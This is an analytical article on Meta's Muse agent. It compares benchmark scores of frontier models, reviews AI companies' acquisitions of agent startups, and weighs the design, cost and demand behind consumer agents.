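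The tie with OpenAI lasted a few weeks at most. By the end of September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 53 on a revised version of the index, against 48 for the strongest setting of Muse Spark 1.3, according to Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 166 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 162, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has been rising by 14 points a year, so a four-point lead is equivalent to about three and a half months of progress. If Muse Spark 1.3 really was as good as GPT-5.6 Sol, Meta was about that far behind OpenAI.

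In October Meta released a stronger model, Muse Wonder, and Artificial Analysis changed its tests again. The scores below are all from the new version of its index, as of November.

| Model | Company | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 62 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 60 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 57 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 44 |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 |

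The two Meta scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), and the top score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Muse Spark 1.3 has no published score on this version, but it would probably score below 44 because Meta describes Muse Wonder as the more capable model. Meta also has a version called Muse Wonder Full, whose overall score isn't public.

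The exact order of the leading models depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. Muse Wonder seems unlikely to match GPT-6.2 Astra overall under any reasonable choice of tests.

Still, a good part of Meta's fall from a tie with OpenAI to 18 points behind in ten weeks must come from the change of tests, not just from rivals' improvement. Meta's gap widened even with GPT-6 Astra, which appears on both the old and new versions of the index. Astra led Muse Spark 1.3 by five points on the old tests and leads Muse Wonder by 13 on the new ones, although Muse Wonder is the better model.

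Artificial Analysis (2026) says that 60% of the new index relies on private test questions or answers, so developers can't easily train their models to score well on them. This matters for Meta because it once tuned unreleased versions of Llama 4 to raise its scores, but it isn't evidence that Meta did so again. The new tests also include harder science and coding, and they widened the gap for open-weight models from three points to 12.

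Science and coding make up half of the index, but everyday errands such as having a birthday present delivered require neither. On AutomationBench, one of the index's tests of knowledge work, Muse Wonder scored about 68%, level with GPT-6 Astra but behind Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 78%. Muse Wonder also passed 6% of attempts at realistic tax work in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 4.8% and Gemini 4 Argon at 3.2%. The best model on that work, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed only 10.8%. Meta's models are therefore closer to the leading models on the sort of work agents do than they are on the overall index.

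For an agent that is free to use, cost may matter more than a few extra benchmark points. Muse Wonder cost $6.95 per task in the index. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 13 points higher and cost roughly $0.94 per task, assuming it cost 15% as much as GPT-6 Astra. But Muse Ember, a small model that Meta introduced in November, cost $0.14 per task and matched Muse Wonder on AutomationBench. These figures are based on developer prices, and Meta's own costs could be quite different.

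Most Muse users may never get Muse Wonder, Meta's strongest model. Meta announced that the model would come to Muse "soon", for subscribers first. Meta planned to use Muse Wonder to develop specialised models for everyone else.

### Rivals buy agent startups too

Amazon and Google hired teams from agent startups before Meta did. In June 2024 Amazon hired the chief executive and part of the staff of Adept, which was building agents that operate office software, and licensed its technology. Meta's deal with Dreamer had the same structure, as did Google's 2025 deal with Windsurf, which reportedly cost more than Meta paid for Manus.

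In October 2025 OpenAI bought the small company behind Sky, an assistant that could see a Mac user's screen and act in their apps. Anthropic bought Vercept, whose agent operated a computer for its user, in February 2026. In November OpenAI agreed to buy the code-storage company Pierre.

By this standard, Meta's choice of targets and the way it structured the deals were normal. It may have made more deals than its rivals in the same twelve months, but the count isn't reliable because companies don't announce every small purchase. Meta's position was more unusual, because it had neither a strong model nor a working agent when it bought Manus. OpenAI and Anthropic already had both when they bought these companies, and were adding to them.

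The outcomes were less typical too, since Meta had to give up Manus and soon parted with Virtue AI's founders.

### Did Meta buy its way back?

The Decoder was right in March 2026 that Meta was behind its rivals. Meta bought agent startups and hired the Dreamer team, then launched a popular agent, but this sequence doesn't show that the deals led to the agent's launch or popularity.

Nat Friedman, who runs AI products at Meta, has denied part of it. In a post that Reece quotes, he wrote that OpenClaw had heavily inspired Muse but that Meta built it "from scratch". After trying OpenClaw in January, Friedman bought hundreds of Mac minis so that his colleagues could use it. Reece adds that Muse, like OpenClaw, uses a file called SOUL to set an agent's character. On this account, the main idea for Muse came from free software whose creator had gone to OpenAI.

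Friedman had reasons to say so besides its being true. After China's order, Meta would not want anyone to think Muse contained code from Manus. A team can also build a product from scratch with people who learned their trade elsewhere, such as David Singleton, Dreamer's former chief executive.

The improvement in Meta's models is harder to credit to the agent startups. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026) records a rise in score from 43 for the first Muse Spark in April to 54 in August, which tied Meta for third place among US laboratories. Manus, Dreamer and Conductor all ran on other companies' models, so they brought little experience of training one. Meta paid for this progress mostly through the Scale AI deal, its researchers' salaries and its data centres.

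### Old parts in a better package

A second group of commentators thinks Meta won through design and distribution. Polat wrote that six months earlier, a bit of tinkering would have let a person do anything Muse can do. He is a committed ChatGPT user but found it clumsy after trying Muse. He counted 10 choices he had to make to start or continue a chat in ChatGPT, including whether to use Chat or Work and where the job should run. Muse has one main chat and no model menu, and is presented as a helper with its own computer.

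The technology blogger John Gruber disagreed about Muse's novelty. Reece quotes him calling it technically groundbreaking because each user gets a persistent virtual machine. But ChatGPT Work already provided a server of the same size, and OpenAI had given ChatGPT agent a virtual computer in July 2025. Polat's view looks closer to the truth, although giving millions of people a persistent machine for free takes considerable engineering.

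Reece puts more of the blame on OpenAI, which he thinks had all the necessary components but hadn't managed to combine them. OpenAI's later decisions suggest that it at least partly agreed. It gave its agents a short name, illustrated them with colourful fuzzy characters, and on December 2 redesigned its phone app to make them easier to reach. Muse users had already been showing off their own furry avatars.

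Cost is another possible explanation, besides poor packaging. Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, told Fortune a month earlier that bringing Dots to a mass audience would require a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI may have understood what people wanted but been unable to afford it. Forlini cites reports that the company expects to burn through $45 billion this year and is struggling to raise $20 billion. Meta can use its advertising revenue to fund a free agent until the agent pays for itself, an ability Polat considers as important as the design.

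The download figures don't show which of these explanations is right, because Muse was easier to use than ChatGPT Work, more heavily marketed and free. If Dots spread quickly among people who already pay OpenAI $20, that would suggest price had been a bigger obstacle than design, though the redesigned app would make this less certain.

### Is there lasting demand?

All of this assumes that consumer agents are worth competing for. In *Muse is having a moment*, Newton (2026) asked whether they were the future "or a mirage". In February, the analyst Benedict Evans, whom Polat quotes, similarly called the use of ChatGPT a mile wide but an inch deep.

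The best evidence of demand is that about a quarter of Muse's users were using it every day in November. That is far from shallow use, if it lasts, but Muse was still new and free, and Meta has not published how many people pay for it. OpenAI said Dots' first users were "eager early adopters", so their use doesn't settle how strong demand is either.

Reliability could also limit demand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Ordering groceries is much easier than research, but people delegate a job to avoid thinking about it. If an agent got one order in 20 wrong, they would still have to check all 20.

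The December release of Dots will show whether an agent appeals to people beyond the most enthusiastic users. It will reveal less about how much people would pay for an agent, because OpenAI added Dots to its $20 plan at no extra cost.
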